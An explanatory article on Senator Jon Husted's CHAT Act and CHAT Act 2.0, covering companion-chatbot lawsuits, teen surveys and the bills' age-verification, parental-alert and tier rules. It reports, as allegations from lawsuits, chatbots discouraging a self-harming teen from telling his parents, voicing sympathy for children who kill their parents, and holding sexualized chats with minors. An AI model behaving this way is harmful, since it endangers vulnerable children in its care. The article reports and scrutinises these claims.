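# Senator Jon Husted's CHAT Act on AI companion chatbots and minors

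## Who is Jon Husted, and what harms is the CHAT Act meant to prevent?

The CHAT Act (Children Harmed by AI Technology Act) is a United States Senate bill about minors' use of companion chatbots. Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio, introduced it in September 2025 as S. 2714. It would require companies that run these chatbots to verify users' ages, get a parent's consent before anyone under 18 gets an account, and alert the parent if the child's conversation turns to suicide. In July 2026, Husted and Andy Kim, a Democrat from New Jersey, introduced a rewritten version, the CHAT Act 2.0 (S. 5154). Both bills lapse unless they become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

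A companion chatbot is an AI program whose main purpose is to simulate friendship, emotional interaction or therapy. *Breaking Down The CHAT Act* (Sparzynski and Frei, 2025) lists Replika, CrushOn AI, Spicychat and Character.AI as examples. Character.AI users talk by text or voice with millions of user-made characters, some of which imitate parents, girlfriends, therapists or celebrities (Bobby Allyn of NPR, in Michigan Public's *Lawsuit*, 2024).

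General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, are AI assistants for many tasks, from homework to programming. Like companion chatbots, they use a language model to generate replies to the user, and a lonely teenager can confide in either kind. The two differ only in their purpose, which is hard to define in law. Sparzynski and Frei warn that the wording of the 2025 bill could also cover ChatGPT or Gemini.

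### Husted's career and the 2026 election

Husted was speaker of the Ohio House, a state senator, secretary of state, and then lieutenant governor (Stevenson, 2026, *Sherrod Brown Beats Jon Husted, boosting Democrats' Senate chances*). In January 2025, Governor Mike DeWine appointed him to the U.S. Senate seat JD Vance had given up to become vice president.

Husted had to win a special election in November 2026 to keep the seat for the last two years of Vance's term. He lost to Sherrod Brown, a Democrat who had represented Ohio in the Senate for three terms until he was defeated in 2024. *Democrat Sherrod Brown defeats GOP's Jon Husted in Ohio Senate race* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the Associated Press called the race for Brown. He led 48.5 percent to 46.6 percent with 88 percent of the estimated vote counted.

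As of 5 December 2026, Husted is still a senator. Senator-elect Sherrod Brown wrote on 20 November that Husted's term ends on 15 December under state law, and that the swearing-in will wait until 3 January if the Senate has finished its session by then (*Answering your questions*, 2026). Ohio could in principle have sent Brown's credentials to Washington sooner, but a spokesman for the Ohio secretary of state ruled that out, saying the law requires Husted to serve the full term (Marietta Times, *Ohio's US Senator-elect Sherrod Brown could get an early start in Washington*, 2026).

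### Technology in Columbus and in the Senate

Technology was a large part of Husted's job as lieutenant governor. He directed InnovateOhio, an office that DeWine created to modernize the state's digital services. In early 2024, InnovateOhio published an AI toolkit that gave school districts optional guidance for writing their own rules for pupils and teachers. While he held that office, the state also adopted a policy on its agencies' use of AI. Husted championed an Ohio law under which social media companies would need a parent's consent before a child opens an account, and the CHAT Act also makes parents gatekeepers.

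Husted has backed a series of technology bills in the Senate, several of them with Democrats. *Husted leads bill to protect children from AI companion chatbots, sexual content* (Office of Senator Jon Husted, 2025) lists two that came before the CHAT Act. The Preventing Deep Fake Scams Act addresses AI-enabled fraud and identity theft. The other bill, with Jacky Rosen of Nevada, would ban the Chinese AI service DeepSeek from federal devices and networks.

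After September 2025, the bills Husted backed were mostly about children. In December 2025 he signed on to the Kids Online Safety Act, which would protect minors' personal data and give parents and minors safety tools. In January 2026 he introduced a bill directing the FTC, the federal consumer protection agency, to report on minors' access to fentanyl through social media. Sammy's Law, which followed in March 2026, is the most similar to the CHAT Act because it would give parents the right to know when a child has dangerous interactions on a social media platform. In June 2026 he and three other senators introduced the SIMS Act, which would set criminal and civil penalties for anyone who runs a chatbot that simulates a child in sexually explicit conversations. *Husted introduces bill to protect kids from sexually explicit AI chatbots* (Office of Senator Jon Husted, 2026) lists these bills.

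Husted presents himself as a supporter of AI development who wants safeguards for children. When he introduced the 2025 bill, he said that "America has to lead the world in developing, applying and safely stewarding AI," and that adults, including the companies that create chatbots, have a responsibility to protect children from explicit content and from encouragement to harmful behavior. He made a similar point about the SIMS Act: "Inventions can be used both for good and bad." This position is common among Republicans who want light rules for AI in general but firm ones where children are concerned. It also explains why the CHAT Act regulates access to a product rather than the underlying models.

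### The Texas case

The press releases for both versions of the bill give only two sentences of background as evidence of harm. Husted's office wrote that chatbots have prompted users to harm themselves and have exposed minors to adult content, and that in a Texas case, a Character.AI chatbot had "encouraged a teenager to kill his parents" over their limits on his screen time. The office repeated both sentences word for word ten months later in *Husted, Kim lead bipartisan bill to protect children from AI companion chatbots* (2026).

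In the Texas case, two parents sued Character Technologies (the company behind Character.AI), its two founders and Google in December 2024. The parents appear only by their initials in *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas' Deceptive Trade Practices Act* (A.F. and A.R., 2024). A.F. sued on behalf of her son J.F., a 17-year-old with high-functioning autism. He had downloaded Character.AI in about April 2023, when he was 15, without his parents' knowledge. They did not allow social media at home, limited his screen time, and had set Apple's parental controls to block apps rated above 12+. Character.AI was then rated 12+, so the controls did not block it.

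According to the complaint, within months J.F. stopped talking, lost twenty pounds, had panic attacks and attacked his mother when she took his phone. She found the conversations in November 2023. In one, a character described harming itself and said it had felt good. In another, when J.F. planned to show his parents his injuries, a character discouraged him by saying they did not sound like people who would care. But one character asked him to promise not to hurt himself again and suggested a hotline.

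The allegation about killing the parents is worded more strongly in some places than in others. A section heading in the complaint reads "C.AI Encouraged J.F. To Murder His Parents," which is close to Husted's wording. In the body, the lawyers allege more cautiously that the product ended up "suggesting that killing his parents might be a reasonable response" to the parents' rules. J.F.'s mother, who testified to a Senate subcommittee as Jane Doe in September 2025, used the phrase "an understandable response" (Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025)).

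When J.F. complained about his limited screen time, the chatbot replied, in a message Michigan Public reproduced, that it was sometimes not surprised to read news of a child killing his parents after a decade of abuse. It added, "I just have no hope for your parents." The reply expressed sympathy for children who kill their parents, which parents would find unacceptable to say to an angry and unwell boy, but it did not tell J.F. to kill his own. In a separate chat, a character modeled on the singer Billie Eilish urged him to "just do something about it," without saying what. The lawyers treat the two exchanges as parts of one pattern.

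Husted's office therefore chose the strongest available wording and dropped the word "alleged." News outlets that used the same verb attributed the claim, as in Law360's December 2024 headline, "Character.AI Encouraged Child To Kill His Parents, Suit Says." The families' lawyers said that the screenshots were unedited, that they showed a fraction of the conversations, and that the defendants held the rest. Without the full conversations, outsiders cannot judge how typical the worst messages were.

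The claims never went to trial. Character Technologies first pushed the dispute into private arbitration, arguing that J.F. had accepted its terms of service at 15. His mother told the senators that those terms capped the company's liability at $100. In October 2025 a federal magistrate judge let one child's claims return to court after an arbitrator found that they fell outside the arbitration clause (Mealey's, *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit*, 2025). In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle the Texas litigation along with suits in Florida, Colorado and New York. The Associated Press (2026) found no settlement terms in the court filings and noted that judges still had to approve the agreements.

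Husted describes the case loosely, but it fits the design of the 2025 bill well. J.F.'s parents had used the tools available to them and still did not know the app was on his phone. Allowing only a parent to register a minor's account directly addresses that problem. The second child in the suit, a girl identified as B.R., began using Character.AI at nine and, her lawyers presume, registered as someone older. She was exposed to what they call "hypersexualized" content for almost two years before her mother found out. Her case supports age verification, because requiring a parent's consent does little if a nine-year-old can avoid the requirement by entering a false date of birth.

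### The lawsuits over suicides

The best-known death is that of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in October 2024. She alleged that he had withdrawn from his life while he held sexualized conversations with a Character.AI chatbot, as Fortune (2025) reported, and that he was messaging it in the moments before his death. Garcia told the Senate subcommittee that the platform had no way to notify an adult when he wrote about suicide. The CHAT Act's parental alert would provide almost exactly what she said was missing.

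Garcia's suit went further in court than the Texas one. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss it on free-speech grounds and let the family pursue its claims, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). The case settled in January 2026, before a trial could decide whether the chatbot had caused the death.

In September 2025, other parents filed two suits in Colorado and one in New York against Character Technologies over a suicide, a suicide attempt and sexual content, according to Law360's *E.S. et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. In *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, McQue (2026) reported on Juliana, a girl from Thornton, Colorado, who started using AI chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health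 harms* reports four settlements in New York, Colorado and Texas besides Garcia's.

All of these suits concern companion chatbots, but 16-year-old Adam Raine had been confiding in ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot, before he died in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI, and his father Matthew testified at the same Senate hearing as Garcia and the Texas mother. Duffy notes that OpenAI has faced further lawsuits over young people's suicides. If the worst outcomes also follow from conversations with general-purpose chatbots, a law that covers only products whose main purpose is companionship would miss part of the problem it is meant to solve.

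In October 2025, after these events, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18. The Kentucky Attorney General argues in a complaint against the company that this was not a complete ban, because minors could still use other features, including Stories, in which they set up scenarios between AI characters. Even so, by the time Husted's office cited the Texas case again in July 2026, minors could no longer use the product in the same form as J.F. and Sewell Setzer had.

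Lawsuits also give a skewed sample of users' experiences, because people sue over harm and not over conversations that helped. John O. McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, makes a related point against strict liability for AI (liability without proof of fault). In a passage quoted in JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), he argues that courts see the injury and cannot weigh it against benefits that are large in total but hard to see in any one case. The families answer that nobody should wait for deaths before examining a product for children, and the Texas mother asked the senators for safety testing before release.

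### Product tests and surveys

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media for families and campaigns for child-safety rules, tested Character.AI, Nomi and Replika in 2025. Its testers easily obtained sexual material, offensive stereotypes and dangerous advice, including a recipe for napalm, and the group concluded that nobody under 18 should use AI companions. Its head of AI programs testified before the same Senate subcommittee (Torney (2025), in *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney*). Tests like these, in which adults deliberately seek harmful responses, are good evidence of weak safeguards but not of how often children encounter such responses.

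To show how common AI companion use is among American teenagers, lawmakers and journalists usually cite the finding that 72 percent have tried it. The figure comes from Robb and Mann's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), a Common Sense Media survey of 1,060 people aged 13 to 17. NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, collected the responses between 30 April and 14 May 2025. EMARKETER's *One-Third of Teens Use AI Companions for Social or Relational Purposes* (2025) explains that NORC drew 719 respondents from a panel recruited by random sampling and 341 from a panel recruited without it, then weighted the combined sample.

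The 72 percent includes anyone who had tried an AI companion even once, and it is not limited to companion apps. Robb and Mann told respondents that AI companions were like digital friends, gave Character.AI and Replika as examples, and added that using ChatGPT or Claude as a companion could count too. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) noted this, and also that Anthropic's terms require Claude users to be at least 18.

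The more detailed answers describe a smaller group:

| What teenagers reported in the 2025 survey | Share | Of whom |
|---|---|---|
| Used an AI companion at least once | 72% | all respondents |
| Used one at least a few times a month | 52% | all respondents |
| Used one every day | 13% | all respondents |
| Used one for social interaction or relationships | 33% | all respondents |
| Used one for emotional or mental health support | 12% | all respondents |
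| Felt uncomfortable with something it produced | 34% | users |
| Took a serious matter to it instead of a person | 33% | users |
| Spent more time with friends than with it | 80% | users |

Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) presents the use of companions as mainstream teenage behavior. That is fair if use means trying them out. Fewer teens reported the kinds of use most relevant to the emotional attachment described in the lawsuits, with 12 percent seeking support, 9 percent having a companion as a friend and 8 percent using one for romance or flirtation. These are still large numbers of children. Some of the use may help them, as 39 percent of users said they had carried a social skill, such as starting a conversation, from the chatbot into real life.

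A newer survey, Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), suggests that different products matter. The polling firm SSRS questioned 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026, and two thirds had used an AI chatbot. When asked which AI tool they used most, 40 percent named ChatGPT and 24 percent named one of Google's products. No companion app appears among the answers, but the survey had introduced the topic with examples such as ChatGPT and Gemini, which may have kept some children from thinking of Character.AI.

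Of the children who used AI, 37 percent had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it and 40 percent had practiced conversations or social skills. Much of this probably happens in general-purpose chatbots, since those are the tools they use most. Of all the children, only 5 percent would go to a chatbot first with a personal problem, while 56 percent would go to a trusted adult and 32 percent to a friend.

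The survey also found that 17 percent of the children who used chatbots had seen something they felt was not OK or not meant for their age. Only a third of these children told a trusted adult the last time it happened. This bears on the parental side of Husted's bill, because parents who rely on their children to report trouble will miss most of it.

### Whether chatbots cause the harm

None of this settles whether chatbots make children ill or whether children who are already struggling seek them out. The complaints describe how children changed after they started using chatbots. J.F.'s family says his decline began shortly after he installed the app, and the messages about self-harm give that account more weight than timing alone would. But he had also struggled at school before he switched to homeschooling, and there was conflict over screen time throughout the period. His history alone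 cannot show how he would have fared without the app.

The 2026 survey found that 54 percent of daily AI users felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33 percent of children who used AI less than once a month or never. Average happiness, on a scale from zero to ten, was 7.9 among daily users and 8.5 among children who never used AI. Common Sense Media states that a single survey cannot determine whether AI use affects children's well-being, their well-being affects their AI use, or something else affects both. One result fits the idea that loneliness comes first: 14 percent of children who often felt lonely would take a personal problem to a chatbot before anyone else, compared with 3 percent of those who hardly ever or never felt lonely. Both effects could also occur together, with an unhappy child turning to a chatbot that then makes matters worse, which is what the Texas family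 alleges. To separate these effects, researchers would have to follow the same children over time or compare groups whose access differs by chance.

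## What would the 2025 bill and the CHAT Act 2.0 require?

The 2025 bill applies one set of rules to every companion chatbot and relies on age verification and parental consent. The CHAT Act 2.0 requires much less at sign-up but has more rules about how the chatbot behaves afterwards.

### Signing up under the 2025 bill

The U.S. Senate's *Children Harmed by AI Technology Act* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as AI software whose "primary purpose" is to simulate interpersonal or emotional interaction, friendship, companionship or therapeutic communication. The definition has no exclusions. The bill also does not exempt small companies, so a hobbyist who offered such a chatbot to Americans would have the same duties as Character Technologies.

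Every user, adults included, would need an account. On the day the law took effect, companies would have to freeze all existing accounts until the holders supplied verifiable age information. New users would face the same check at sign-up. The bill doesn't specify a technology. It requires only a commercially available method "reasonably designed to ensure accuracy," a standard Sparzynski and Frei call vague. An identity document or a face scan would probably qualify, but a typed date of birth probably would not, because it gives the company nothing to check.

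If the user turned out to be a minor, the company would have to link the account to a verified parental account and obtain verifiable parental consent before the child could start chatting. The bill does not define "parental account" or specify whether the company must check that the adult is the child's parent. According to the Office of Senator Jon Husted, a parent would have to register the account on the child's behalf. But the bill's text would allow a teenager to fill in the registration form, provided that the parent's account and consent were in place before the first conversation.

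Companies would also have to block minors from any companion chatbot that engages in sexually explicit communication, a term that covers written descriptions as well as images. This rule applies to the whole chatbot, not just to the child's conversations with it. A company that offered erotic role-play to adults but filtered it out for teenagers might therefore have to block teenagers altogether, depending on whether the filtered version counted as a separate chatbot, which the bill does not specify.

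### During a conversation

The company would have to monitor a minor's conversations for suicidal ideation and "immediately inform" the parent if it appeared. Both parent and child would receive contact details for the national suicide prevention lifeline. The definition of suicidal ideation includes thoughts of self-harm, so J.F.'s messages about his injuries would have triggered an alert. Neither version makes an exception for a child who is in distress because of the parent who would receive the alert.

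This bill defines suicidal ideation as something a minor expresses, so an adult who wrote about suicide would have no right to the lifeline details. Husted's office, however, described the lifeline requirement as covering "any user."

Adults would also see the "not human" pop-up. It would appear at the start of each interaction and at least every 60 minutes after that, and users could dismiss it. According to the press release, the pop-up would also identify all of the chatbot's statements and characters as AI-generated, but the bill's text requires only a notice that the user is not talking to a human.

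Companies could collect, use and store age information only as far as strictly necessary to verify age, obtain consent or keep compliance records. This limit does not cover users' conversations, which may reveal more than a birth date does.

### Enforcement and the safe harbor

The FTC would have 180 days from enactment to issue guidance, and the duties would begin one year after enactment. If the FTC met its deadline, companies would have about six months to build their systems around the guidance. The guidance would not be binding. The FTC could sue only over a violation of the law itself, but a company could cite the guidance as evidence that it had complied.

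The FTC would treat a violation like a breach of one of its rules against unfair or deceptive practices, which would allow civil penalties. State attorneys general could also sue on behalf of their residents for court orders, damages or restitution. They would normally have to notify the FTC first, and they could not sue a company over a violation while an FTC case about it was pending. Neither version gives families a right to sue under the act.

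The safe harbor would free a company from liability if it could prove that it had done three things:

- relied in good faith on age information that the user provided;
- complied with the FTC's guidance;
- reasonably conformed to accepted standards for age verification, and applied them consistently and in good faith.

The first condition fits poorly with the duty to verify. The clause seems reasonable if "age information" means an uploaded document, because it would protect a company deceived by a good forgery. But if the term means a typed date of birth, the clause appears to excuse a method that the rest of the bill rules out. The third condition reduces this problem, since a company that only asked for a birthday would struggle to show that it had followed accepted verification standards.

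A second difficulty is that the safe harbor applies to any violation of the act, although two of its conditions concern only age. A company with excellent age checks could try to use it after failing to alert a parent to suicidal messages. The company would not meet the second condition, however, if the FTC's guidance dealt with alerts and the company had ignored that guidance.

### Which chatbots the CHAT Act 2.0 covers

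Representative Mike Lawler, a Republican from New York, had already narrowed the definition in a House version of the 2025 bill. That version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Children Harmed by AI Technology Act* (2025), kept the duties in Husted's bill but excluded customer service bots, video game characters that talk only about the game, and simple voice assistants. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026) lists it as H.R. 7218 and describes its definition as narrower than the Senate's.

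Husted and Kim adopted similar exclusions in the U.S. Senate's *Children Harmed by AI Technology Act 2.0* (2026), or S. 5154. They introduced the bill on 28 July 2026, and the Senate referred it to its Commerce Committee. Husted's office posted the text as an unnumbered draft, *Children Harmed by AI Technology Act 2.0*. The office's 2025 draft of the *Children Harmed by AI Technology Act* has the same wording as the official S. 2714, so the posted draft of 2.0 is probably a good guide to S. 5154.

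Under the posted text, a chatbot counts as a companion chatbot only if it simulates a relationship "across multiple interactions," a phrase the 2025 bill lacks. The definition excludes chatbots that cannot remember or build on what a user has told them, and those built for "a highly specialized and narrow task," such as customer service, business operations or research. But it adds educational chatbots, including tutors, which the 2025 bill covered only if their main purpose was to simulate interaction with the user.

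The exclusion for productivity and research tools might not help general-purpose chatbots, because a product with so many uses is hard to call narrow. OpenAI would instead have to argue that neither companionship nor education is ChatGPT's primary purpose.

### Age and parents in the CHAT Act 2.0

Every user would still need an account, but the company would only have to ask for the person's age and date of birth. If the answer indicated that the user was a minor, the child or a parent would have to supply a parent's contact details. The company would then have to turn on child-protective settings that let the parent monitor and limit use and that notify the parent of suicidal ideation.

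This process omits the 2025 bill's requirements for age verification, a verified parental account and parental consent. A child could enter a friend's email address as a parent's, and the text does not require the company to check it. It also does not expressly require the company to tell the parent that the account exists, so the first message a parent received could be a suicide alert. A child as young as B.R. could still get an account by entering a false date of birth. The age question applies only to people opening an account, and the text has no equivalent of the 2025 bill's freeze on existing accounts.

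Companies might still choose to check ages more carefully than the bill requires. It defines a "minor user" as a user who is a minor, whatever age the user gave. Several of its duties, including the hourly notices and the memory ban described below, therefore apply to a 15-year-old who claimed to be 20. The posted text has no safe harbor, so a company that relied on that claim would have no express defense. It could protect itself by verifying ages anyway, or by giving every user the version meant for minors.

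### Six behaviors to prevent

For chatbots in every tier, companies would have to take "reasonable measures" to prevent six kinds of behavior:

- encouraging or normalizing self-harm, suicide or physical violence;
- sexually explicit communication with a minor;
- misleading a minor into believing that the chatbot is human;
- claiming to be a licensed medical or mental health professional;
- creating emotional dependency, simulating a romance with a minor, or leading a minor to see the chatbot as an emotional partner;
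- helping anyone promote, create, solicit or distribute child sexual abuse material.

The 2025 bill directly regulated only one of these, by blocking minors from sexually explicit chatbots. The reply J.F. received about children who kill their parents could count as "normalizing" even if it did not count as "encouraging."

Senator Husted's office describes this list as a prohibition on harmful behavior with minors. The duty is weaker than a prohibition, because a company that had taken reasonable measures would not break the law if its chatbot still did something on the list. It is also broader, because the items on violence, false professional claims and abuse material are not limited to conversations with minors.

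### The three tiers

Tier I covers educational chatbots that cannot offer companionship or therapy, or otherwise create a strong parasocial attachment (a one-sided emotional bond). Companies would have to remind minors at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human. The chatbot would not be allowed to claim to be a person or a licensed professional.

The words "not capable of" are a problem because a tutoring chatbot built on a modern language model can usually hold a sympathetic conversation if a pupil starts one, which would take it out of tier I. But if nobody marketed or reasonably used it mainly for companionship or therapy, it would not belong in tier II or tier III either, and would have only the duties that apply to all companion chatbots.

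Tier II covers chatbots that people market or "reasonably use" mainly for friendship, companionship or emotional interaction. Minors would get a reminder at least every 60 minutes that the chatbot is neither human nor a licensed professional. At least every 90 minutes, they would also get a "nudge-out notification," a pop-up suggesting a break. A child could dismiss the pop-up, so the "use limits" mentioned in the press release would restrict use only if a parent set them through the controls.

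Companies with tier II chatbots would also have to publish evidence-based protocols for detecting suicidal ideation and referring minors to the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline. They would have to notify parents "without unreasonable delay," and their chatbots could not provide crisis counseling or de-escalation. Referral could be hard to distinguish from counseling. The character that suggested a hotline to J.F. did what the bill would require, but it also asked him to make a promise, which a cautious lawyer might regard as de-escalation.

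The strictest tier II rule would ban the chatbot from keeping any memory or history of previous interactions with a minor, except what the company needed to comply with the act. Without that history, long attachments like those in the lawsuits would be harder to form. However, the text does not define "interaction," and the ban would achieve little if a conversation could stay open for weeks and count as a single interaction.

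Tier III covers chatbots marketed or reasonably used for mental health treatment, therapeutic communication or "quasi-therapeutic support." Minors could use them only under the supervision of a licensed medical or mental health professional. The text does not specify whether the professional must follow each conversation or could just review a monthly summary. Tier III chatbots could not diagnose minors, make treatment decisions or act as standalone providers of mental health care. Reminders and break notices would each appear at least hourly, and the rules on crisis protocols and parental notice resemble those in tier II. The memory ban does not apply, perhaps because supervised treatment needs continuity.

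### Where companionship becomes therapy

Some products clearly belong in tier III. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of Wysa, an anxiety and therapy chatbot with over 11 million users. Replika, marketed as a friend without judgment, looks like a tier II product unless its users' behavior is considered. A tier II chatbot must be "not used" for therapeutic communication or quasi-therapeutic support, and the text sets no minimum amount of such use.

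In Robb and Mann's survey, 12 percent of teenagers sought emotional support from companions. If that support counts as quasi-therapeutic, many ordinary companions would fall into tier III, and minors could use them only under a licensed professional's supervision. A narrower reading, based on how a company markets its product, would keep most of them in tier II. The FTC could settle the question by rule, but companies would have to choose a tier before they knew the answer.

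### Data, research and enforcement in the CHAT Act 2.0

The CHAT Act 2.0 has broader privacy rules than the 2025 bill. Companies could not use minors' conversations, inferred emotions or behavioral profiles to target advertising at them. They would need verifiable parental consent to sell a minor's data or share it with any third party; the posted text requires such consent nowhere else. This rule has no exception for contractors, so a company might need a parent's consent to store a minor's chats with an outside cloud provider.

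The CHAT Act 2.0 would let minors delete their conversation history, which could keep parents from monitoring it. Companies with tier III chatbots would also have to document their training data and how they collect data from minors, and follow health privacy safeguards that the FTC chooses. The new version lacks the 2025 bill's specific limit on age information, although a stated birth date is less sensitive than a scanned passport.

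The National Institute of Standards and Technology would study whether tier II and tier III chatbots contribute to self-harm, suicide, manipulation, emotional dependency and the exploitation of minors. The text sets no deadline for the study and limits it to adverse outcomes. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could fund studies lasting more than a year that also assess benefits, which would give better evidence on whether chatbots harm children on balance.

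The FTC and state attorneys general would enforce this version as they would the 2025 bill. The FTC could write binding rules but would not have to, and it would publish annual reports on compliance in tiers II and III. The duties would take effect 180 days after enactment, possibly before any rules existed. Other federal and state privacy laws would stay in force unless they conflicted with the act. Neither version contains a general preemption clause.

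| | 2025 bill | CHAT Act 2.0, posted text |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots covered | Companionship, emotional interaction or therapy; no exclusions | The same across multiple interactions, plus education; excludes narrow-task chatbots and those without memory |
| Age check | Verified age | Stated age and date of birth |
| Existing accounts | Frozen until age is verified | No provision |
| Parent's role at sign-up | Verified account and consent | Contact details |
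| Suicidal ideation | Immediate notice to parent; lifeline details | Notice to parent in all tiers; crisis referral in tiers II and III |
| Sexual content | Minors blocked from chatbots that engage in it | Reasonable measures to prevent it with minors |
| "Not human" notice | All users | Minors only |
| Memory of past chats | No rule | Banned for minors in tier II |
| Therapeutic chatbots | Same rules as other companions | Minors need licensed supervision |
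| Data | Limits on age information | Limits on advertising, sale and sharing; right to delete chats |
| FTC's task | Must issue guidance | May issue rules; must report annually |
| Safe harbor | Yes, with three joint conditions | None |
| Takes effect | One year after enactment | 180 days after enactment |

### A three-hour session

Suppose a 15-year-old chats without a break for three hours, and the company shows each notice as late as the text allows. The child would see these notices:

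| Minute | 2025 bill | Tier I | Tier II | Tier III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not human | Not human | Not human | Not human |
| 60 | Not human | – | Not human or licensed | Not human or licensed; take a break |
| 90 | – | – | Take a break | – |
| 120 | Not human | – | Not human or licensed | Not human or licensed; take a break |
| 180 | Not human | Not human | Not human or licensed; take a break | Not human or licensed; take a break |

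That makes four notices under the 2025 bill. Under the CHAT Act 2.0, there would be two in tier I, six in tier II and seven in tier III, where a professional would also have to supervise. The Congressional Research Service warns that users may come to ignore repeated labels, and cites research suggesting that constant reminders could pose mental health risks for vulnerable people.

If the same child mentioned suicide at minute 100, the 2025 bill would require the company to message the parent immediately and give both parent and child lifeline details. In tiers II and III, the company would have to notify the parent without unreasonable delay and refer the child to 988. In tier I it would need a system for notifying the parent, but the text sets no time limit and requires no referral to a crisis line.

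### A promise missing from the posted text

Husted's press release and *Senators Kim and Husted Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect Children* (Office of Sen. Andy Kim, 2026) both list "pre-deployment risk assessments" among the safeguards for higher-risk chatbots, but the posted text does not require them. The closest provision is a risk management program for tier III, under which employees would monitor the chatbots, keep records and learn about crisis de-escalation. A company might need to test a chatbot to show that it had taken reasonable measures against the six behaviors, but the text does not require testing before release, which J.F.'s mother had asked for.

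## What did supporters and critics say, and did the rewrite answer them?

Most of the published criticism of the 2025 bill came from free-market groups and the technology industry. They objected mainly to its definition of a companion chatbot and to age verification, and Husted and Kim changed both in the CHAT Act 2.0. The rewrite did less to address two other problems, one involving children with unsafe homes and the other involving the First Amendment.

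### Support from Count on Mothers

When Husted introduced the 2025 bill, his office quoted one outside supporter, Jennifer Bransford, founder of the research firm Count on Mothers. Bransford said mothers "overwhelmingly support" making platforms verify age and notify parents about mental health risks. She added that 97 percent of U.S. mothers believe the federal government should require technology companies to prevent and reduce harm to minors.

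The 97 percent figure concerns a general principle, not this bill. A mother could agree with the principle and still refuse to upload her passport so her son can use a chatbot. Husted's office published the number without the sample size, date or question wording, so readers cannot judge how well it represents American mothers.

More is known about a later survey by the same firm. Klein (2026) reports in *Moms Across the Political Spectrum Urge Caution on AI in Schools* that Count on Mothers worked with researchers from the University of Chicago and University College London to survey 2,290 mothers between 20 October and 30 November 2025. About 30 percent were conservative, 28 percent liberal and 40 percent moderate. Two thirds named unsafe or inappropriate content as a top concern, and only 6 percent had few reservations about AI. The firm's sign-up page offered an anonymous online survey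 that took about five minutes. If the firm relied on volunteers, worried mothers may have been more likely to take part.

Other polling also suggests that parents want rules. In its *NPU POLL* (2026), the advocacy group National Parents Union reported at least 79 percent support for every chatbot safeguard it tested, with little difference between the parties. The group did not ask about the CHAT Act.

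Rep. Mike Lawler introduced the House version in January 2026 and called it bipartisan (Office of Rep. Mike Lawler, *Lawler Introduces Legislation to Protect Children From Harmful AI Companion Chatbots*, 2026). Neither Husted's nor Kim's press release on the CHAT Act 2.0 quotes an outside endorser or mentions Count on Mothers.

### Who signed the coalition letter

On 16 September 2025, thirteen organizations wrote to Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, to oppose the 2025 bill. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, a free-market advocacy group, led the letter, which the R Street Institute (2025) posted. The other signers were:

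- think tanks and advocacy groups: the R Street Institute, Abundance Institute, American Consumer Institute, Competitive Enterprise Institute, Consumer Choice Center, Libertas Institute, Pelican Institute, Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) and Stop Child Predators;
- two technology trade groups, NetChoice and Chamber of Progress;
- a consultancy, Ginn Economic Consulting.

A news report excerpted in R Street Institute's *Tech-backed think tanks join on letter opposing Senate chatbot bill* uses the label "tech-backed" in its headline but gives no details of anyone's funding. NetChoice has the clearest industry link. It represents Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and Amazon, according to JURIST's *US federal appeals court restores Ohio social media restrictions for minors*. The signers said the bill might cover Amazon's Echo speaker, among other products.

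### Would the definition cover ChatGPT and Siri?

The signers called the definition "hopelessly broad." They argued that people like generative AI because it can converse as a person would, so software that simulates "interpersonal" interaction must include ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They said the definition also covers Siri, customer support chats and AI characters in video games. David McGarry of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance developed this argument in the Washington Examiner's *Jon Husted’s AI age verification bill is dangerous for children’s privacy* (2025). He wrote that a Google search retrieves information, while ChatGPT simulates a conversation, which is interpersonal by nature.

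This argument leaves out the words "primary purpose." Most people talk to ChatGPT to get something other than conversation, such as an answer or a piece of code, just as they talk to a pharmacist to get advice. By the same test, a court would probably exclude Siri, which exists to carry out commands, and support chats, which exist to deal with complaints.

The critics have a stronger case with products in between. Consumer Choice Center's *The CHAT Act* cites conversation practice in the language app Duolingo and the game Covert Protocol, whose characters use AI to respond to players. Such characters exist almost entirely to simulate people, and the 2025 bill makes no exception for games. The center also notes that OpenAI made ChatGPT warmer after some users found it too formal. That does not make companionship ChatGPT's main purpose, but the bill does not specify whether the FTC should judge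 a product's purpose by its marketing, its design or how people use it. Given that uncertainty, a cautious company might verify every user's age.

Lawler responded within five weeks with a House draft, dated 20 October 2025, that deleted the word "interpersonal," which the coalition had relied on, and added exclusions. The CHAT Act 2.0 restored the word but kept similar exclusions. Husted's office said leaving out customer service and video game bots would address "several industry concerns."

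The exclusions largely settle the argument about customer service and simple voice assistants. They help game developers less than the press release suggests, because a game character is excluded only if it can't discuss anything outside the game, and players can often draw a character that runs on a language model into other topics. Duolingo may even be worse off. Critics had cited it as an example of accidental coverage, but the CHAT Act 2.0 deliberately covers educational chatbots, although its lightest tier imposes few requirements on them. ChatGPT's treatment still depends on its "primary purpose."

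### Age checks and stolen identities

The coalition's main objection was to age verification. If a company or its contractor stores scans of users' documents or faces, hackers can steal them. Parental consent adds a second set of records, and the signers expected parents would have to prove they were legal guardians. The bill does not expressly require that proof, but a company might ask for it to make sure the consent was valid.

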